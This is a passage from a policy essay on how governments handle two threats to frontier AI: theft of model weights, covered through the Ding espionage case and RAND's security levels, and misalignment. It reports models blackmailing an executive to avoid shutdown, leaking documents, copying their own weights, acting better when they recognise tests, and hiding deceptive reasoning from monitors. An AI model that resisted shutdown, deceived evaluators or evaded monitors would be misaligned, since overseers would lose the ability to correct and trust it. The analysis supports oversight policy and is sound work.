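The government plays a strong role at the beginning and end of this sequence and almost none in the middle. When the engineer is recruited, the FBI needs a reason to look at him. A wiretap under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires probable cause that he is working for a foreign power, and at first he may think he has met an investor. He might have had to report the contact if he held a security clearance, but he doesn't.

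While a thief is copying a company's files, only its own employees are in a position to stop him. If they notice, management still has to decide whether to call the FBI. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The *New York Times* reported the following year that executives had told staff but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Counterintelligence officers would normally expect to judge for themselves whether a hacker has such ties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury.

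By the time an engineer is tried for stealing a model's weights, the foreign intelligence service already has them. Prosecution may deter other engineers, and sanctions may make the stolen copy more expensive to use, but neither recovers it.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding's case is a real example of this sequence. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The export rule on sharing technology with foreign nationals would therefore not have applied to him when he began copying files in 2022.

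According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the engineer uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google trains and runs its models on this equipment. He did not take model weights, so a competitor could use the plans to build a better data centre but would still have to train its own model.

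According to the original indictment of March 2024, he avoided notice by copying text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. He also founded a company in China, Zhisuan, while still at Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts prosecutors' allegation that during one of his trips to China, an intern used his identification card to make it seem that he was in the office. Google discovered the full extent of the copying only at the end of December 2023, about nineteen months after it began. The FBI searched his home within days.

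In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict a former Google worker on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

In August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven economic espionage convictions and left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He had earlier rejected Ding's argument that a foreign government must have sponsored the theft, and Courthouse News quoted his finding that section 1831, the economic espionage statute, contains no such requirement. Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew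 about the benefit to China's government, and when.

The timing of the evidence weakened the prosecutors' case that Ding stole the files to benefit the Chinese state. He had uploaded them by the spring of 2023, but the clearest evidence of his interest in the state came from later that year, when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. MLex (2026) reported in June that Judge Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he copied the files. But the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the August order, in which Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

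The sentence was correspondingly light. Prosecutors sought nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria imposed a day less than twelve months, which was still above the standard range of zero to six months. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

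Then, on 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had given it seed money, along with three firms linked to MiraclePlus. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan knowingly took part in or benefited from "significant theft of trade secrets". That wording matches the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The department first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Officials can use it without proving beyond reasonable doubt that a thief meant to help a foreign state. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified countermeasures.

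The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a business in China from the government of China, and that distinction decided the case. Theft counts as economic espionage only when someone can prove the link to a state, and a thief who hopes to get rich in China may never create that link. When the espionage convictions were overturned, the government still had the theft convictions, an appeal and a sanctions law, so its response to the threat did not depend on a single instrument.

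### Whether a state has stolen weights

The Ding case is not an example of a state stealing frontier weights, because Ding took other secrets and the finding of a state link was not upheld. The two leaks that RAND counted in 2024 don't qualify either, because neither was a known intelligence operation. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an older Mistral model.

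These cases leave open whether a state has stolen frontier weights. A competent intelligence service tries to leave no trace, a developer may never notice, and a government that learns of a theft through its own spying has good reason to keep quiet. Without a confirmed case, the argument for guarding weights against states rests on what such services have stolen from other industries and on the value of the weights. This matters for the comparison with misalignment because officials accept the threat of theft before the worst version of it has publicly happened.

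### RAND's security levels

Counterintelligence officers can count cases and convictions, but a developer can't judge from those totals whether its defences would hold. RAND tried to measure this in its 2024 study of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including fourteen senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unknown software flaws to bribing employees. They generally included a method only if they found a real attack that had used it, most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or several experts vouched for secret cases.

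The study sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind one operation, and experts estimated how feasible each attack method was for each class. Each security level describes defences that would probably stop the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
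| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an ordinary insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's highest-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The size of the weights helps the defender. A thief could send out a two-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than eighteen days, which gives security staff time to notice. Ding's documents would have taken only minutes to send under the same limit.

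Companies soon used RAND's levels as a shared vocabulary. In February 2025 Google DeepMind tied its security recommendations for future models to them. RAND itself extended the scheme to the techniques behind the models. A leak of these techniques would matter a great deal, because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways they could leak. The experts they consulted rated human methods, such as drawing information out of a talkative employee, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

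Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the part of the secret that their job requires. At the upper two levels, this involves shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. These measures slow research, and companies may need government help to carry out some of them.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well developers meet these standards, because RAND does not certify anyone and much of what the public knows comes from the companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers may already follow the practices of the lowest levels and could probably reach the third. When Anthropic adopted stricter protection for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but expressly excluded the most capable state operations and insiders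 recruited by a state. That standard would not have covered the engineer in the example above, although government counterintelligence exists to catch people like him.

### Distillation and the politics of China

Distillation also tests the claim, because it fits the legal categories badly and officials still responded quickly. In February 2026, the same month Anthropic made its accusations, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was distilling American models. The "model theft" bill cleared its committee two months later. The White House denounced the campaigns and, The Next Web reports, promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

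Distillation probably reached the security agenda more because of who was accused than because of what they were accused of doing. If three Canadian companies had opened fraudulent accounts to train cheaper models, Anthropic might have sued them, but the White House would be very unlikely to have offered the company intelligence. The case supports the idea that a named rival makes a threat legible, and it suggests that fear of China accounts for some of what legibility seems to explain.

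Both parties share that fear. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65, with 146 Democrats in favour, to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In April 2025 the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat together published a report accusing DeepSeek of spying, stealing American technology and evading export controls.

Agreement about the threat has not settled what to do about it, and a political constituency that keeps an issue on the agenda can still lose to a commercial interest. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers, over objections from members of both parties who thought the sales would strengthen the laboratories they were worried about.

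### Where the fit is loose

The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A private company's weights, trained with private money, usually meet none of these conditions, so the government cannot classify them and require everyone who works with them to hold a clearance. A company also cannot obtain clearances for its whole research staff on its own initiative, because the government grants them only to people who need access to classified information.

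Several frontier developers have defence contracts, and some of their employees hold clearances. But the security rules in those contracts apply to the government's information and may not cover the company's main research network, so much of the protection for the most valuable models is voluntary. A developer chooses its own security level, pays for it, and competes with companies that may have chosen a lower one. It also has to recruit from an international pool of researchers, many of whom could not get an American clearance.

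Legibility does not guarantee resources, because even a threat that fits existing security institutions well can lose the staff assigned to it when political priorities change. Under Patel, the FBI reassigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, according to data that Senator Mark Warner obtained and The Bulwark reported. Former agents told the publication that specialists on Chinese, Russian and Iranian espionage now regularly take turns on immigration cases. The additional counterintelligence money in the 2027 request may make up for some of that loss.

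A familiar category can also misdirect investigators. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many others concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or positions. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and prosecutors dropped several prominent cases. The department ended the programme in February 2022 after critics argued that it had treated ties to China as grounds for suspicion. Investigators had a named actor and a number they could report, but prosecuting academics over grant disclosures did little to prevent espionage.

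### The Manhattan Project

The wartime project to build the atomic bomb had almost all the security measures that AI companies lack. The Army controlled the sites and much of the workforce. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, guards watched the fences and censors read the mail. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided the work so that most employees knew only their own part. His own counterintelligence force investigated about a hundred cases of suspected espionage. He also knew whom to watch for, testifying in 1954 that he had considered Russia an enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

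Soviet intelligence still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed on detailed descriptions. The Americans had accepted British officials' word that he could be trusted. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, independently offered the Soviets his help, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches. Groves's officers caught none of the three during the war. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from decrypted Soviet messages in 1949, and in August of that year the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years.

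The comparison with AI depends on what the spy is trying to steal. Fuchs carried much of what he knew in his head, so his case is more like the theft of an algorithmic technique than the theft of several terabytes of model weights. Controls on copying might stop an engineer from removing weights, but no fence could have stopped Fuchs from remembering a design. Groves's precautions may also have kept out other spies, and there is no sign that Germany obtained anything comparable. But Groves still failed to stop the intelligence service he most distrusted, even though he had a recognised enemy, ample money and legal powers that no frontier developer has.

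## Who is responsible for misalignment

Groves at least knew which country's agents to look for. A misaligned model is not an agent of any country, so the first of the six tests, whether the threat has a named actor, is hard to apply. An investigator can name the model, but it has no nationality, employer or bank account to check, and no court can try it.

The other tests give mixed results. On doctrine, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the federal government to write plans for specific AI emergencies, including loss of control, and noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk. Political support is growing. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes mounting public anxiety about AI agents that escape control. Whether any office has suitable instruments depends on what the law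 allows each agency to do. The measure of success is the hardest test, for scientific reasons as much as political ones.

### A copied file and no thief

In the espionage example, an intelligence officer paid an engineer to copy his employer's best model over several weeks. In the equivalent misalignment case, the same file leaves the same servers in pieces, but the model copies itself to a rented computer outside the company without anyone telling it to.

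| Stage | If a spy took the weights | If the model made the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | The FBI may notice the recruitment | The Commerce Department may test the model, if the developer agrees |
| Copying | The developer's security staff | The same staff |
| Report to the government | Mostly the company's choice | Mostly the company's choice, with some duties in California and the European Union |
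| Search | The FBI, with a warrant | The FBI, if it can show a judge evidence of a crime |
| Trial | The Justice Department | No defendant, unless a person was also at fault |
| Response abroad | Expulsions, sanctions and trade restrictions | No state to punish, only requests for help if the copy runs in another country |

The government is nearly absent from the middle of the sequence in the theft case, and with misalignment it is also weak at the beginning and end. Both American crimes of trade secret theft require a person or organisation with a particular intent, and sanctions require someone to target.

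The investigation would probably begin as a search for a spy. At first the company would know only that its file was gone, which looks like theft, and the FBI could use its ordinary powers to find out who took it. But as the evidence pointed more clearly to the model, the legal basis for the investigation would weaken, even though the unauthorised copy would be just as dangerous.

Wasil and colleagues imagined a similar problem from inside the company. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees worry about a new system but do not know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. This imagined case is not evidence of what officials think. Wasil and colleagues used it to argue for a hotline staffed by specialists, government inspectors stationed at AI companies, and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies.

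### The FBI and CISA

The FBI can investigate federal crimes and threats to national security. The attorney general's 2008 guidelines for the FBI's domestic work define these threats as international terrorism, foreign espionage and sabotage, foreign computer intrusions, and other matters that the attorney general adds. An attorney general could therefore add runaway AI models without asking Congress, but the guidelines do not mention AI.

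President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, assumes a human culprit. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Its policy statement, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to hardening computer systems against "external threats" and protecting intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". A developer's own model isn't an external threat or, in the usual sense, an adversary.

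The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a more flexible category, the cyber incident. Federal law defines it as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers a computer system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. The definition does not require an attacker. A model that copied its own weights to an outside machine would plausibly qualify, because the weights would no longer be confidential.

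But CISA has little power to act on that category inside an AI company. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the June order asks it for more of these, but it mostly offers private companies advice and voluntary help. So CISA could recognise the event in the example and still have no authority to inspect the model or make the developer switch it off.

### The National Security Agency

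The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has a centre for AI security, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and several offices have renamed themselves as a result. The new term has the same legal definition as the old one, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, so it doesn't widen anyone's mandate.

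Congress gave the centre two main tasks in a law reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, an entry in a database of AI laws. One is to write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. The other is to promote the secure adoption of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Both tasks are defined in terms that fit a hostile outsider, but a third clause lets the NSA's director add any function he considers appropriate.

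NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines SI security as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This would cover misalignment, since a robot arm that learns to block a camera instead of grasping an object has learned the wrong thing. But the next sentence narrows the work to protection from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", and the rest of the page is about adversaries.

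In the 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress also asked the centre for guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries, Lawfare reports. Congress did not ask for similar guidance on misalignment that arises without sabotage.

The June executive order also has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a developer may submit a model, and agencies then test its hacking skills against a classified benchmark. If the director designates the model, the developer lets the government use it first, for at most 30 days, and only then shares it with other trusted partners. The limit was reportedly 90 days in earlier drafts.

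This process could help with misalignment indirectly, because a model that can break into computers is more dangerous if it does so unasked. But the designation depends on what a model can do, regardless of who directs it, so a model that systematically deceived its developer would fall below the threshold if its hacking skills were modest. The developer's participation is also voluntary, and the order expressly rules out its use as authority for compulsory licensing or approval. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so it might cover more than hacking.

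### The Commerce Department's centre

The body that seems best suited to the problem began with a wider purpose than it has now. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a class of powerful, general-purpose models by the serious risks they could pose. It gave three examples of these risks: making it easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

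The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct and survey industry for national defence, to require reports from companies developing such models. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department who owned the weights, how they protected them, and what their tests had found, including any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. The order thus covered both theft and a model's own evasion of control. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

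The government set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement. Under a national security memorandum of October 2024, the institute was to test, among other things, whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own. It could not require developers to submit their models, so it relied on agreements with them.

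On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre changed its name again in 2026, under the president's order on terminology.

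NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's present remit, which is to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These risks resemble the first two dangers in Biden's definition. The third, evasion of human control, is not listed, though "such as" leaves the list open.

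The centre's remit mentions behaviour that resembles misalignment only in foreign models. The centre is to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. That would cover a Chinese model that behaved well in tests and badly in use, but staff would have to handle the same behaviour in an American model under a more general heading, such as the security of AI systems.

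In practice they have some room to do so. The centre's research blog has an article about cheating on evaluations of AI agents, which is close to specification gaming. A centre with a narrow remit can still employ people who understand misalignment, but their work on it is easier to cut when nobody has asked for it. In March 2026 CNAS recommended adding alignment to the centre's focus areas, including models' capacity for strategic deception and hidden communication.

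The centre has useful access to models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the most a model can do.

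That method suits tests for weapons knowledge better than tests for misalignment. Examiners learn more about whether a model *can* help design a pathogen when its safeguards are off, but to learn what it *would* do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, they need to test the version the company will use, in realistic conditions.

The centre is also small and unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 it hired and lost a director within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In October, the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. The move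 might give the centre's work more influence, but critics quoted by the Associated Press feared political pressure on its findings.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with the president in September 2026 comes closer than any other official American text to naming misalignment. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, which is almost exactly the question of misalignment. But the accord gives this job to auditors who work with the companies, and the Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that the president announced days later, has not clearly taken on the job either.

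### The Pentagon and its own systems

The Defense Department already has rules for machines that behave in ways their operators didn't intend. Its 2020 ethical principles for AI require that people be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A separate directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Both rules apply even when there is no adversary, and both follow the same tradition as the department's nuclear safety standards.

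Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act builds on this by creating a team to write standards for the AI models that the department develops or buys. The standards cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The team must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and closes by 2030. It works under the department's chief AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 with its programmes unchanged.

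The department also has an independent director of operational testing, whose office checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions before they go into full production. The office can find a misaligned targeting system if its tests are good enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff to 46 people while its job was getting harder.

Pentagon documents show that officials know what misalignment is and have decided to tolerate some of it. According to CNAS, the chief AI office's lexicon defines alignment as a measure of whether models' behavior reflects human preferences or values. The department's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

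Congress also created a committee in the department to look at AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee under Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

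Much of the committee's task concerns the Pentagon's own use of such systems. It must propose ways to keep human judgement in military decisions and prevent misuse, and assess how commanders would maintain oversight, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". The last item concerns loss of control, though the law does not use the term. Two of the committee's six main duties concern adversaries' use or development of advanced AI, and none directly concerns a private American developer losing control of its own model. The committee reports to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its legal authority ends that December.

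A proposal from June 2026 divided the two threats more sharply. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), from Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, would give the Pentagon a permanent programme to prepare for artificial general intelligence. The programme's duties would include strategies to protect model weights from nation-states. Alignment appears instead in the qualifications for staff and the curriculum for senior officers. Staff would have to understand alignment, but their listed duties would not include working on it. The proposal also includes war games about advanced AI and an emergency response plan, and planners could use either to practise for a loss of control.

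Even where the Pentagon's mandate covers misalignment, it has only a customer's leverage. It can refuse a model, demand changes before buying it, or disconnect a system from its networks. In the copied-weights example, the model was running on its developer's servers, where the Pentagon has no general right to inspect it.

### Britain's institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. All the dangers he emphasised involved people misusing AI, so the change could have made misalignment a lower priority.

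The institute's research agenda, published three months later, included autonomous systems, methods for controlling untrustworthy models, and alignment. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with partners that included the Canadian government, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to about £27 million. The British government had assigned misalignment to a body with "security" in its name, paid for work on it and hired people who understood it.

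The institute, however, is part of the science and technology department and is not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to hand over a model, delay a release or report an incident. If the copied-weights example happened at a British developer, the institute would probably have the government's best-qualified people to advise on it, but the company would still decide whether to shut down the model.

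### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office comes closer to having full responsibility for misalignment. It supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to meet that requirement. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

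Developers that sign the code must also report serious incidents. The first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, and the code explicitly includes cases in which a model exfiltrates its own weights. Unlike American law, the code treats a spy stealing the weights and a model copying them out as the same kind of incident, with the same deadline.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the Act behind it is binding. The AI Office is scheduled to begin enforcing the Act for these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission also sought about €9 million of technical help to assess such risks, and loss of control was one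 of the six subjects.

The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American developer uses only internally. It also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The office is a market regulator, not a security institution, which suggests that a government can make an agency responsible for misalignment without first classifying the problem as an espionage or military threat.

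### California's emergency office

California, home to several frontier developers, gave part of the responsibility to its Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

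The law defines four kinds of incident. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, each of which counts only if it causes death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

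In one respect, California's law covers misalignment more readily than theft, because a model's deception of its monitors can be reportable even if no one was hurt. A developer might have to report within 15 days if its model deceived its monitors to copy the weights, but might have nothing to report if a spy quietly copied them.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a use the European rules may not cover. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the emergency office mainly receives information. The law does not let it inspect a model or order a shutdown, and nothing in the office's history suggests that it has many experts on neural networks.

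### The measurement problem

None of these bodies has a generally accepted way to tell whether a model is aligned. CNAS finds few reliable signs of whether developers' current efforts are sufficient, and those efforts are especially hard for outsiders to judge. The European code does not resolve this, because it leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and decide which they can accept.

Success against theft is also hard to measure, but RAND at least describes the attacker that each level of defence should stop. Walske's limits for nuclear weapons were clearer still, because everyone agreed on what an accidental nuclear detonation was. Experts disagree about what to count when measuring misalignment. A model that invents a citation and a model that secretly copies itself both depart from their developer's intentions, but a single failure rate covering both would be of little use to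 an official.

Suppose officials chose one kind of failure and set a limit of one in a million tasks, as Walske did for accidents. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Verifying the limit with that confidence would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. That would be expensive but perhaps possible with software, whereas Sandia could hardly have run three million crash tests on bombs.

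The larger difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. Let *f* be the rate of failure in ordinary use and *r* the share of tests that the model recognises. If it always behaves well in tests that it recognises, and as usual in the rest, the testers will see

observed failure rate = (1 − *r*) × *f*

If a model's failure rate in use (*f*) is 5 percent and it recognises 80 percent of tests (*r*), the observed failure rate is 1 percent, a fifth of the true figure. If it recognises every test, the observed rate is zero however often it fails in use. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

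Real models do not switch neatly between good and bad behaviour, but they can behave better when they recognise a test. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models to misbehave when they met a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training.

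A badly chosen target could also make misalignment harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes catch a plan to deceive in that reasoning. CNAS warns that if government buyers penalise developers when such plans appear, the developers may train their models to hide the plans without changing the behaviour.

Sandia's engineers avoided a similar difficulty because they could predict how each safety device would behave in a fire. Nobody yet understands neural networks well enough to build an equivalent device with the same confidence. Caution about official targets is therefore reasonable, but it does not justify leaving misalignment out of an agency's remit. The Commerce Department's centre runs biosecurity tests even though they are also imperfect.

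### Mandate, authority and measure

Some governments have made institutions responsible for at least part of the misalignment problem. The EU's AI Office has a mandate that covers loss of control, and it has legal power over developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has a mandate, money and expertise but no such power, while California has a reporting duty but little expertise to support it. Within the US federal government, the Pentagon is responsible for unintended behaviour in the systems it uses.

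Under the published texts, no American security institution has an express duty to look for misalignment in a private developer's own models, and none has general authority to make the developer correct it. Classified instructions or the unpublished testing framework could impose such a duty, but they could not easily grant that authority, because new powers to compel companies would normally need a basis in law.

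These gaps need different remedies. The commerce secretary could add misalignment to the centre's remit in one sentence, as CNAS in effect recommends. Authority over developers would probably require Congress, or a president willing to use the Defense Production Act as Biden did. An agreed way to measure misalignment depends on research succeeding, which no official can order. Treating the three gaps as a single lack of legibility would make the first look harder to close than it is.

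The history of the American centre also weakens the claim that misalignment is too unfamiliar for officials to handle. In 2023 a federal executive order named evasion of human control as a danger and attached a reporting requirement to it. A new president later revoked the whole order, including both provisions, apparently because he objected to its regulation of AI in general.

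## Treating a misaligned model as an insider threat

The existing category most likely to cover misalignment is the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access uses it, knowingly or not, to do harm. Since 2012, American agencies that handle classified information have had to run insider-threat programmes, each led by a senior official. If a misaligned model counted as an insider, governments would not need a new category for it. Officials would already have a doctrine and an office for dealing with it, and that office could at least cut off the model's access.

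Two publications from June 2026 make this case. One is the memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues, a joint work of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In the other, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) argues that agencies should examine trusted AI systems much as they examine trusted officers. Graves is a professor of intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina. Both publications draw on an experiment that Anthropic had published a year earlier.

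### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic introduced the term "agentic misalignment" for harmful acts that a model takes on its own initiative while pursuing a goal. It described such models as possible insider threats in the subtitle of its June 2025 report.

In the best-known scenario, researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude emailed him a threat to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

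Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. In one version, the model was threatened with replacement and its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new strategy. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

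These figures do not estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers had closed off most other ways for the model to avoid replacement, and they placed the compromising facts where it would find them. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, but in less than 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

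Later models did better. According to Graves, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "near zero". The company had found that training models on examples of correct behaviour helped little, while training them on the reasons for it helped much more. But Sonnet 4.5 also often seemed to recognise misalignment tests, which may account for part of the improvement. The experiment shows that models with access to sensitive information can misuse it, but it gives no reliable rate of misuse for any model now in use.

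### The memorandum's argument

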